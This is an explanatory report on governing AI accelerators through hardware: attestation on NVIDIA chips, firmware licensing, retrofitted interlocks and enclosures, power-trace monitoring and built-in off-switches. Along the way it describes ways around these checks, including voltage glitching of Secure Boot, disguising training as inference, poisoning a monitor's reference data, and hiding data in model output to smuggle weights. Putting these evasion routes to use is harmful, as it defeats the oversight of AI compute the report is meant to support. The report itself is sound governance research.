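# Retrofitting existing AI accelerators versus designing new chips for hardware governance

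## What does a hardware guarantee require, and what does an H100 already provide?

AI accelerators are chips built to train and run AI models. Developers use them by the thousand in data centres, and NVIDIA's H100 is one of the best known. Hardware governance is the proposal to equip these chips with mechanisms that prove to an outsider how their owner has used them, or that block forbidden uses. Regulators might use such mechanisms to check compliance with domestic law, and governments might use them to check one another's compliance with a treaty. It is still unclear whether engineers can add them to chips already in service or chip makers have to design them in from the start. The answer depends largely on what the mechanism must guarantee and who might try to defeat it.

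*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a claim that a developer might have to prove: "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP". A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic. Lawmakers use the total as a rough proxy for a model's capability, and the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

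To believe the claim, a sceptic needs access to data about the work itself. Data from a single accelerator reveals little, because every chip in a large training run spends its time multiplying matrices. Verification therefore requires counting the operations on each chip and tracking results as they pass between chips, but adding up these counts can include the same operations twice. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a chip A that performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back labelled 3,000. If A adds that label to its own tally, it gets 5,000, though only 3,000 operations took place. They propose that every chip keep a log with a separate figure for each chip whose work fed into its data. Each log would take up roughly 30 megabytes in a cluster of a million chips. The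 count also has to cover data from outside the run, since a developer could otherwise feed in the product of an earlier run and call it training data.

The sceptic also needs a trusted key. The hardware must sign the count digitally, and the signature is useful only as long as nobody can copy the private key and sign false counts with it. Something must also prevent tampering or leave evidence of it, because the developer keeps the chip in its own building and can take its time opening it, probing it or feeding it false signals. If the claim is about the future ("we will not train a model above *X*"), an accurate record is not enough, because the owner can stop keeping it. That kind of promise needs hardware that can stop the chip.

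The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposal to meet all these needs with two components. The *guarantee processor*, which is small and simple enough for outsiders to audit, observes the accelerator and checks its use against stated rules. The *secure enclosure* is a physical barrier around the accelerator and the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure shows detectable signs of interference, and a tamper-responsive one also erases the keys or disables the chip.

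The kind of enclosure needed depends on whether the goal is *verification*, which proves what a chip has done, or *enforcement*, which stops it from doing what the rules forbid. Petrie and Aarne connect these goals to two kinds of adversary. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape detection, so tamper evidence and random inspections can deter it. Their commercial example is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in rigging cars to pass emissions tests. A state that secretly breaks a treaty while claiming to keep it is also a covert adversary. An overt adversary no longer cares whether it is detected. A government that openly abandons a treaty might put thousands of specialists to work on the chips it holds and then repeat any successful attack across its whole fleet, so the chip has to disable itself before the attackers get through. In either case, Petrie and Aarne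 do not ask for perfect security, only that cheating be more trouble than it is worth for most actors in most circumstances.

### The flexHEG reports and their four routes

David Dalrymple, of the UK research funder ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), devised the original concept. In its strictest form, set out in a short memo of August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by highly skilled physical tampering, without permanently ruining the chip. On 23 August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) followed with an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, that set out a full design. They were confident that some version was feasible but uncertain how secure it could be. Three longer reports commissioned by ARIA, dated April 2025, cover the general idea,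 the technical options and the uses in international governance.

The definition of a hardware guarantee has loosened. In Dalrymple's 2024 memo, the chip would enforce agreed rules by itself and report to nobody. By 2025, Petrie and colleagues had come to think key parts of this were infeasible for early versions, partly because a chip cannot observe malicious intent, and they widened the term to include devices that only verify. The change matters a lot for retrofitting, which means adding a guarantee after manufacture, because an unmodified H100 falls far short of the memo's standard but has parts that can help with verification.

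Petrie and Aarne distinguish four routes by which a guarantee could reach an accelerator.

| Route | What changes | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs on the processors that manage the accelerators | Outsiders can write it, and it is quick to deploy | The operator can run something else instead |
| Firmware | Low-level code on the accelerator or on parts beside it | Devices can refuse unsigned code, and it can run on the chip itself | The manufacturer has to sign it, and auditors cannot easily check a proprietary chip |
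| Retrofitted hardware | A component added to an existing server or swapped into it | Less reliance on the accelerator's designer | Easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator |
| Integrated hardware | Circuits in the chip or on its board | Best security and best access to data | Slowest to arrive, and no help for chips already sold |

Petrie and colleagues argue that an ideal design would start from scratch with reliability and trust in mind, but that practical designs should reuse existing technology wherever possible and fit the chips and servers that people already have.

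### What NVIDIA built into the H100

The H100 already has several relevant features. NVIDIA added them for commercial reasons, mainly so that customers could rent H100s in the cloud without trusting the cloud provider.

The H100 already has signed firmware. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a mechanism called Secure Boot checks at start-up that NVIDIA has signed the code, and the hardware then blocks any change until the next reset. An old version with a known flaw would also pass this check, so rollback protection is needed to prevent a return to it. The H100 appears to have this protection too. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a server that uses the confidential features with firmware version 1.8.0 or later for Hopper, the H100's generation, cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. NVIDIA also fuses a key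 into each chip to serve as the chip's identity.

NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), which include the H100, reportedly contain between 10 and 40 small management processors, according to Petrie and Aarne, and some of these run a unit with access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. The guarantee logic could therefore run on these processors if NVIDIA were willing to write the firmware. The H100 also has performance counters, which Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* already track floating-point operations, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and power.

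The most important feature for verification is confidential computing, which runs a workload inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is an isolated area designed so that even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter its contents. With an H100, the TEE includes both the accelerator and a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, which must be a suitable Intel or AMD model. The virtual machine and the accelerator exchange only encrypted data.

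### Attestation, step by step

Confidential computing also provides attestation, a signed statement of which device and software are running. NVIDIA's white paper explains the chip's part in this, and Petrie and Aarne describe how the company EQTY Lab extends attestation to a record of training. The combined procedure runs as follows.

1. The H100 starts up, and Secure Boot admits only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
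2. The driver in the protected virtual machine and the firmware on the accelerator agree on a secret key and encrypt the messages between them.
3. The accelerator provides evidence of its identity, firmware and settings, and a verifier checks this before the workload begins.
4. Hardware keys in the main processor and the accelerator sign a record of the software loaded at the start, along with a session key for this particular run.
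5. The session key signs any code or data that the developer loads afterwards.
6. The developer hands an auditor detailed logs of all the software and data, and the auditor checks them against the signatures.

If everything matches, the auditor has good evidence that a genuine chip in a known configuration ran this software on these data. The auditor can then estimate the number of operations from the training program and the amount of data, and compare it with *X*. The developer has to reveal those details to the auditor, although Petrie and Aarne think later versions could run the check automatically and sign only the verdict.

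The auditor does not learn what else the chip did. NVIDIA describes a standard mode, CC-Off, which the operator can choose and in which none of the confidential features is active. A developer could train a modest model under attestation and a far larger one on the same chips the following week, leaving no signed record of the second run. So attestation can support the claim "this model took less than *X*" but not "we have trained nothing bigger". To support the second claim, Petrie and colleagues suggest compute accounting, in which the developer produces verified records of all its workloads and shows that they add up to the full capacity of its data centres. Time in CC-Off mode would appear as a gap in the accounts, provided the auditor knows how many chips there are. The H100's confidential computing only verifies, so it would not have prevented the larger run.

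Claims about operations are also harder to verify because an H100, as shipped, cannot give an auditor a valid attestation and a readable hardware count at the same time. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA disables the performance counters in full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is computing. A development mode leaves the counters available, but NVIDIA (2025) warns in the August release notes for its confidential-computing software that a GPU started in that mode will fail attestation. The restriction seems to be more a matter of policy than of circuitry, so new firmware might remove it.

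Physical attack is the harder limit to overcome. NVIDIA designed the confidential mode to withstand basic physical attacks, such as a device that listens in on the connection between accelerator and server, but its white paper places "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. That exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer, whose provider would risk losing business by attacking it. In governance, the suspected attacker is the machine's owner, who has the chip, the tools and plenty of time, and the H100 has no secure enclosure to hinder an attack. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to defeat the TEEs of mainstream processors, including some that depend on physical access. Petrie and Aarne judge that attested software may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat it. Between states, they would use it as a stopgap while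 better hardware is developed, and would supplement it with tamper evidence, extra sensors and intelligence work.

### From one accelerator to a rack

The discussion so far covers a single chip, or at most a single server. Frontier training uses far more chips, and Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described NVIDIA's confidential computing as an early-access feature that worked within one server. The companion overview described a stricter limit, with no support for workloads that span several GPUs. NVIDIA's documentation now describes broader support than either.

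NVIDIA now offers a mode called Protected PCIe for the H100 and the closely related H200. It puts eight accelerators and the four switches that connect them into one confidential virtual machine, and attestation covers both the accelerators and the switches. NVIDIA removed encryption from NVLink, the fast connection between accelerators, to improve performance.

Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption circuits in NVLink itself, but NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes still limited it to one GPU per confidential virtual machine. A user in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later confirmed that eight-GPU systems with the B200, a Blackwell chip, worked with a newer driver. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 for multi-GPU use. Vera Rubin, announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a whole rack. According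 to VentureBeat, it encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. NVIDIA describes the platform's chips as in full production.

This sequence gives some evidence about what can be retrofitted and what needs a new chip. Drivers and firmware were enough to take the H100 from one protected accelerator to eight, but encrypting the links between accelerators at close to full speed required new chips.

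A rack of 72 is still a small fraction of a large cluster. The August 2025 notes also list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential computing on the chips they cover. GPUDirect RDMA lets other devices, such as network cards, read and write accelerator memory directly, and clusters use it for fast traffic between servers. An auditor could in principle collect attestations from 2,000 eight-chip servers one at a time, but separate reports would not by themselves establish which servers had worked on the same model, and a count of operations depends on knowing which ones did.

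### How a 2026 taxonomy rates these features

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how ready they are for use in governance. The scale has four levels: currently deployable, near-term (needs engineering but no basic research), requires R&D (plausible but has no working prototype) and speculative. Where sources disagreed, Ansari followed the more cautious one.

Most of what the H100 could contribute is rated "requires R&D". Workload attestation through a TEE gets this rating because it lacks multi-GPU support, TEEs have a record of being attacked, and some cryptography is fixed in the hardware, so replacing an outdated method means replacing the chip. On-chip metering of operations and FlexHEG devices get the same rating. Reusing the existing counters would be the cheapest way to meter operations, but NVIDIA made them for debugging and exposes them through firmware interfaces,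 and Ansari considers this the weakest option against an adversary. Remote attestation tied to a renewable licence is rated near-term if it builds on today's commercial TEEs, but "requires R&D" if it has to withstand a state that physically possesses the chip.

The objection about multi-GPU support is partly out of date. Ansari took it from the flexHEG overview of April 2025, and by August of that year NVIDIA's release notes covered the eight-accelerator mode. A weaker form of the objection still holds, since eight accelerators are far fewer than 16,000. The objection about physical attack is unaffected, because protecting more chips doesn't make any one of them harder to open.

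How much that matters depends on the opponent. A commercial firm trying to avoid a reporting rule would mostly look for firmware flaws or disguise its workloads, and Ansari thinks that signed firmware and a hardware root of trust, both of which the H100 has, can in principle deal with much of this. A nation state could take individual chips apart in a laboratory, but it could not plausibly do so for many thousands, so the realistic aim is for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, much as in nuclear verification. Ansari therefore favours adapted performance counters for domestic regulation with cooperative providers, and enclosed guarantee processors for agreements between states. Existing H100s seem able to support the domestic half of that plan, but NVIDIA disables the counters in confidential mode, so a regulator would have to accept counts without attestation or persuade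 NVIDIA to change the firmware.

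## What can firmware changes or added hardware do for chips already installed?

New firmware could make an installed H100 enforce a rule without anyone opening the server. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version called offline licensing, a five-step procedure in which a chip works only while it has a valid licence from a regulator.

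1. The chip starts up, and Secure Boot confirms that the manufacturer has signed the firmware.
2. The firmware looks for a licence, which is a small file containing a device ID, a licence ID and a number of clock cycles. The regulator has signed this file with its private key.
3. The firmware checks the signature, checks that the device ID matches the chip, and checks that the licence ID is higher than any used before.
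4. If the licence passes, the firmware records its ID, so that nobody can use it twice, and adds the cycles to a meter.
5. The meter runs down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts until its owner supplies another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under six days. The owner can load licences by any route, so the chip needs no internet connection.

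Clock cycles measure only how long a chip has been in use, and a licensed chip can train any model. Offline licensing therefore works against thieves, smugglers and owners whom the regulator has cut off, but it cannot enforce a limit on FLOP by itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest pairing it with verification software. The regulator would renew a licence only after auditors had seen evidence that recent work followed the rules. This would support a promise about how unmodified hardware will be used, although a violator could keep breaking the rules until the current licence ran out.

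The scheme needs NVIDIA's cooperation, because the H100 accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The same signature protects the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware. Petrie infers from NVIDIA's product brief that the H100 has the necessary security features, but is unsure how much secure memory is free to record used licences. If only tens or hundreds of bits are free, the regulator would have to issue fewer, longer licences. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six.

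Owners also have to cooperate once, by installing the update. After that, rollback protection stops them from returning to the old firmware. Petrie proposes requiring the update by law or making it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. These measures might work on a cloud company, but would hardly affect someone who has smuggled chips and no warranty.

A determined owner could also attack the signature check, usually by loading altered firmware and disturbing the chip's voltage at the exact moment Secure Boot checks the signature. This can make an unprotected chip accept the firmware. Petrie thinks physical attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Those obstacles offer some protection against a company, but much less against a state with a large budget.

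### Using the processors already on the chip

Firmware could also run more detailed rules on the chip's management processors. The GPU System Processor is the best placed of these, with full access to the chip. Its signals stay on the same piece of silicon as the accelerator, so they would be hard for an attacker to alter.

Outsiders would have trouble checking it, however, because the design is proprietary and an auditor who read the new firmware would still have to trust the hardware beneath it. Security experts interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), often favoured a separate region of the chip reserved for security. NVIDIA's accelerators instead have the System Processor, which has a broader purpose. A rival government probably would not accept NVIDIA's word about the firmware,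 though an American regulator might.

### Where could a separate guarantee processor go?

A separate guarantee processor would be easier to audit, but it would need access to the accelerator's data. Petrie and Aarne consider three places to put it in existing servers, all of which connect through PCIe, the standard link between a server's main processor and its plug-in devices.

| Position | Data it could read | Ease of fitting | Ease of faking its readings |
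|---|---|---|---|
| Device in a spare PCIe slot | Accelerator memory, if the system allows direct reads | Easy where a slot is free | A skilled attacker could alter data on its way through other components |
| Server management module | Power use and other board data, possibly accelerator memory | Easy where the module plugs in, and it matters little for performance | Easier, because the main data traffic does not pass through it |
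| NIC | Traffic to and from other servers, and possibly accelerator memory | Other makers can supply one, but it affects performance and operators have custom networks | Harder for network traffic, which has to pass through it |

The examples of spare slots and plug-in management modules come from the NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators, so older H100 servers may be less convenient to retrofit. NVIDIA's confidential computing also blocks other companies' devices from reading memory directly, so an H100 could not both provide attestation and let those devices read its memory unless NVIDIA changed this.

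Petrie and Aarne favour the NIC because it can act as an *interlock*, a component that traffic must pass through to reach the accelerator. The guarantee processors in the NICs would create the encryption keys for a cluster and share them only with approved devices. This would establish which servers were working together, which separate attestations do not, and would allow the processors to keep other servers out. An interlock also treats the accelerator as a black box, so the interlock's designers need less help from the chip maker.

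Traffic on NVLink never crosses the NIC, so the eight H100s in a server can exchange data without using it, as can all 72 accelerators in an NVL72. A run on 16,000 H100s would have to use the NICs, so an interlock on them could show how many servers took part. To count the operations inside each server, it would also need memory reads, performance counters or some other source. Many data centres also have a second network for storage and the internet, which would need its own guard.

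### What encryption would cost

Moving the interlock closer to the chip would close the NVLink gap, but the interlock would then have to handle much more data. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computation it would take to encrypt each connection on an H100. They allow about 75 operations per byte, 50 for encryption and 25 to detect altered data, and divide the total by the chip's peak of 1.98×10¹⁵ simple integer operations per second.

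| Connection | Data per second | Operations per second | Share of H100's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe, towards the NIC | 128 GB | 9.6×10¹² | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB | 6.75×10¹³ | 3.4% |
| Accelerator memory | 3,000 GB | 2.25×10¹⁴ | 11% |

(Their printed formula for PCIe repeats the memory figure of 3,000 GB by mistake, but the 0.5% result fits 128 GB.)

The same report guesses that developers could bear a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with high-level political support. Judging roughly by those figures, developers could afford encryption at the NIC in almost any circumstances, and modern NICs already have circuits for it. Encrypting NVLink would probably require regulation, while encrypting memory would probably require high-level political support. Space is also a problem, because an add-on close to the chip has to fit without slowing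 the chip's access to memory. The NIC is therefore the realistic place for an interlock on installed H100s.

### Can an existing server get a secure enclosure?

A guarantee processor in a NIC does little if the owner can rewire the server around it. The quickest protection would be tamper-evident seals and round-the-clock cameras, which inspectors already use to monitor nuclear material. Data centres usually have cameras already. People reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but defeating them unnoticed across a large share of a data centre would be much harder.

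A stronger enclosure has a mesh of fine conductors in its walls. Cutting or drilling the mesh changes its electrical resistance or capacitance, which sensors detect. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. To make the enclosure respond to tampering, Petrie and Aarne suggest adding capacitors that send a destructive voltage through the chip. These capacitors could go on existing boards because they require no change to the accelerator.

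Heat is the main engineering difficulty with secure enclosures. IBM and Private Machines sell enclosures with the highest US government rating for physical security, but these protect small cryptographic processors that produce far less heat than AI accelerators. In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues calculate that a chip giving off 700 watts, about what an H100 produces, would run 42°C hotter than the outer face of a copper wall 2 cm thick. That might be tolerable with good cooling outside, but a Blackwell B200 can give off 1,200 watts. An enclosure around both chip and cooler would have to let heat out without leaving an opening for tools. Air could pass through metal foam with no straight path through it, or a sealed liquid loop could carry heat to an exchanger in the wall.

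Repairs are the other difficulty, because every repair inside an enclosure is an opportunity to tamper. Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. An enclosure around a whole server or rack is easier to design than one around a single chip, but it is more likely to contain something that breaks. Spare accelerators inside the enclosure could help if the network can work around the failed ones.

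TamperSec makes enclosures for AI hardware and was recruiting engineers to design and prototype tamper detection, according to a job notice that jonathan h posted on LessWrong. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) linked flexHEG to physical measures that destroy sensitive components when someone tampers with the hardware. Petrie and Aarne think that nation states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though the cost of doing so for each device is hard to estimate. If that cost is high, enclosures could still protect a fleet of thousands of devices.

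### Leaving the chip alone

Another approach is to monitor the accelerator from outside without modifying it. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chip, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Only the first depends on what the chip maker built in. They argue that security features in existing chips will probably have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

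Inspectors could fit taps and sensors to existing data centres, and both sides could examine the devices first, but full coverage would be difficult. To tap all traffic between accelerators, engineers would have to redesign the networking hardware next to the chips, some of which shares a package with them. Taps further away are easier to fit but miss more traffic. Measuring power use precisely might require a sensor for every chip, which means making and installing millions, while one per rack would leave a larger margin of error. Taps and sensors can reveal a violation but cannot stop the chip, so on their own they suit verification between parties that still care about being caught.

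*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Secure Gateway Device that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would overwrite parts of each packet that could hide a message, release packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carried no signal, and calculate a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the contents. The verifier would receive only the hashes, but could later demand the data behind any of them and have a separate facility rerun the computation. Optical splitters would let each side check the other's equipment.

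The team designed the gateway for sites with 100,000 accelerators or more but has not built it. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They have estimates of how much data could leak, but no detection rates. Reruns of an AI model do not match perfectly, which leaves room to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or piece of a word) of output. If 200,000 accelerators each produce 2,000 tokens a second, 40 megabits per second could leak, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computation more exactly repeatable would shrink the leak. The gateway makes the results of secret training harder to take out of the building, but it does not help detect the training itself.

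### What power measurements can reveal

The first flexHEG prototypes were modest. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues described a proof of concept under construction from off-the-shelf parts, with open-source hardware and software. Each unit was expected to cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor. It was meant as a starting point for other researchers rather than a secure product. Petrie and Aarne later mentioned a prototype that took high-resolution power measurements, but reported no results from it.

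Two studies from 2026 report results. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. Training stands out because power dips briefly at the end of each cycle, when the model's weights are updated.

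They then disguised training as inference in four ways and recorded 680 more traces. They tested a classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. For three of the disguises, it caught at least 99% of the training. The hardest disguise mixed inference with short bursts of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. The classifier caught between 48% and 88% of that training, and adding a rule that looked for the power dip raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

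Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip and probe in November but needed no examples of training. The verifier records the work the operator declared, and software flags anything that looks different. The recordings totalled 23.4 hours, and all the AI work in them used one small model of 168 million parameters. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows containing training, including training under five disguises. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

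Those figures are Kimpson's own. The paper also cites Gargiulo and Kulp's results and a study by Rahman and Tajdari, who reached 98% accuracy with the chip's built-in telemetry but only 43% against a LoRA disguise. Kimpson did not test that disguise, so the 99.9% figure does not show that the new method would work against it.

The false-alarm rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because the chip was idle for almost all of the 8.8 hours and the half-hour of declared inference is too short to rule out six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 1,800 an hour in a cluster of 16,000 chips.

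A dishonest operator would probably attack the reference recording, which the verifier has to make on the operator's own chip. The monitoring software uses 340 windows of declared work to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to them, detection of one hidden run fell from 100% to zero, and there were no extra alarms to reveal the problem. Testing the software with undisguised training would not have revealed the problem either, because the software still detected that kind of training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and test the software with well-hidden training.

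Classifiers can also fail when moved from one setting to another. On Kimpson's recordings, one of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers missed that hidden run completely. Their version trained on disguised examples caught it, but also labelled every window of prompt-reading, a normal part of inference, as training.

An outside probe is still harder to fool than the chip's own telemetry, which the operator's software could forge or replay. To fool the probe, the operator has to change the workload itself or tamper with the equipment. But the verifier needs physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. Both studies used a single H200, so neither shows how well the method works on a rack or a cluster.

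### What a full retrofit would take to develop

Petrie and Aarne outline how an outside group could develop a complete retrofit for $10 million to $100 million. They divide the work into four projects, which could run partly in parallel.

| Project | Result | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclosure | Tamper-evident protection for existing data centres | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | A review of existing NICs and an open-source processor design | 12–44 |
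| Record of computation | A verified log of operations and data movements across accelerators | About 24 |
| Automatic checks | Software that tests the log against agreed rules | 14 or more |

The estimates add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, with no upper limit on the work for more sophisticated checks. Combining the four parts into a working system would take further effort. Development would cost far less than the $120 billion for replacing 4 million H100s, but the estimates exclude manufacturing and installing the devices.

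A well-funded outside group could design a new NIC, but data-centre operators would still have to install it and might have to replace their own network systems. Petrie and Aarne suggest that if operators refused, the group could use less critical parts, such as the server management module, and accept weaker security. They regard integration with current hardware as the main uncertainty. If it proves too difficult, the guarantee would not be available until chip designers built it in.

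## What would a purpose-built chip gain, and when would it reach most computing power?

A chip maker that builds guarantee hardware into the design can avoid several weaknesses of a retrofit. The guarantee processor can sit on the accelerator's own silicon, as the System Processor does on NVIDIA's chips, with direct access to the chip's state and to signals that are hard to alter. An interlock on the chip could also cover the NVLink traffic that never reaches the NIC.

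Building the guarantee processor into the chip also makes it harder to divert accelerators that lack one. With an add-on, someone can divert accelerators before a technician fits it. Petrie and Aarne point out that when both parts come from the same mask, the template a factory uses to print a chip, every chip in the batch has both.

The enclosure can also be smaller, covering only the chip, which leaves less surface to attack and lets the manufacturer fit the enclosure early in the supply chain. Getting past it would probably take advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. Petrie and Aarne would still add a larger enclosure to keep such tools away from the chip.

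### Disabling a chip from the inside

The biggest gain from a purpose-built chip would be in enforcement, because a new design can include parts that permanently disable the chip. One such part is the antifuse, a tiny connection that starts open and closes permanently when a high voltage is applied. A designer could spread thousands or millions of antifuses through an accelerator and make the chip work only while they are in a particular pattern. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would close many of them at once and ruin the chip. Nobody can add antifuses to a finished chip. Closing them requires a source of high voltage, so an attacker who disables that source first may prevent the response.

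In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes a chip that stays off unless it keeps receiving permission. The design builds on the offline licensing scheme for firmware, in which one successful attack on the signature check could unlock the chip. Petrie's design instead uses thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, that each check their own licences and perform a simple but essential task, such as addition or routing data.

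1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever issues the licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the circuit and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops.

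An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits around them. The chip also holds no secret key to steal. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need roughly 0.5% as many transistors as the H100's 80 billion.

The main adversary in Petrie's threat model is a secret, non-state, billion-dollar project that tries to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Defending against a state that openly attacks its own chips is a more ambitious goal. Thousands of blocks give no protection if someone steals the issuer's signing key or breaks the signature method, because every block would then accept false licences. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign and mixing different kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography.

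The scheme would also have to issue 2 billion licences a day under Petrie's assumptions of a million chips, 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day. Chips would need new licences after every restart. Like the firmware version, the off-switch could not enforce a limit on training FLOP without separate verification. Petrie's paper describes a design but reports no tests on manufactured blocks.

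### What built-in hardware costs

All of this depends on the chip manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne expect each type of accelerator to need years of preparation and substantial help from its manufacturer, whose designs are usually secret. Baker and colleagues write that tightening the security features may mean delaying or replacing the whole AI chip, which goes against the manufacturer's commercial interests.

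Security also conflicts with auditability. Guarantee circuits spread throughout a chip are hard to remove, but also hard for outsiders to check and for another company to reuse. A compromise is to put the guarantee processor in a self-contained block and publish its design. Petrie and colleagues suggest extending OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for security circuits. These would be only a starting point, since Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to have enough computing power to recheck the work of one of Blackwell's 192 main computing units. Auditors would also have to scan randomly chosen chips to confirm that the factory had followed the published design.

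The number of chip families is also growing, and a guarantee in NVIDIA's chips alone would not cover the others. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) mentions chip projects at Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Google's TPUs are already a large part of the supply. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Google's partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

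Designers could avoid repeating the work for every chip family by putting the guarantee processor in the high-bandwidth memory that all leading accelerators use. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that major memory makers were trying to add processors to this memory. But O'Gara and colleagues note that if designs vary, an attack on one would work on only a fraction of all chips.

### Would rival states trust it?

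Rival states may have another reason to want a new design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that commercial security hardware would often be too weak for a treaty. Its designers usually prepare for less determined attackers and hurry to get chips to market, and buyers are poorly equipped to judge its security. A rival government might also suspect a deliberate flaw. Some people have speculated that the US National Security Agency secretly weakened two American encryption standards, and a weakness in a physical barrier could be even harder to spot.

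States could respond by reviewing an existing design together and asking for every choice to be justified. If some were still suspicious, they could develop a new design jointly. Two blocs unable to work together could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Aarne and Petrie accept that this duplication would raise costs, perhaps from 5% of the chip's price to 10%.

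Existing software, firmware and processor logic may be adaptable, because experts can check them after someone else has designed them. Physical defences are much harder to verify this way, so the enclosure is the component most likely to need a new, jointly made design.

The trust argument supports new security components more than it supports new accelerators. An enclosure is separate from the accelerator, so states could design one jointly and put it around servers they already have. They could also add a jointly designed interlock.

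Making new chips allows inspectors to oversee the factory, which retrofitting does not. Aarne and Petrie propose posting representatives of each bloc at production sites, assigning chips to testing centres at random and examining about one finished device in 1,000. If someone has compromised *n* devices and inspectors examine a share *p*, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At that inspection rate, the chance is 63% for 1,000 compromised devices and above 99.99% for 10,000. The check would probably catch an attempt to compromise enough chips for a large training run, but it could miss the single device needed to smuggle out a finished model. For chips already sold, inspectors could only take samples apart and compare them with the manufacturer's documents.

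None of this matters much for domestic rules, because a regulator can demand documents from companies under its own jurisdiction. It also matters less for export controls. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a government can enforce these even if other states don't trust the mechanism, although foreign customers may be more willing to buy chips they can check.

### How long would the change take?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to change all leading designs. Older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They estimate two to four years for retrofits if integration is easy.

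| Milestone | Time from start | If work starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofits reach data centres | 2–4 years | January 2029 to January 2031 |
| All leading new designs include guarantees | 1–4 years | January 2028 to January 2031 |
| Older chips no longer matter at the frontier | 3.7–7.9 years | Late 2030 to late 2034 |

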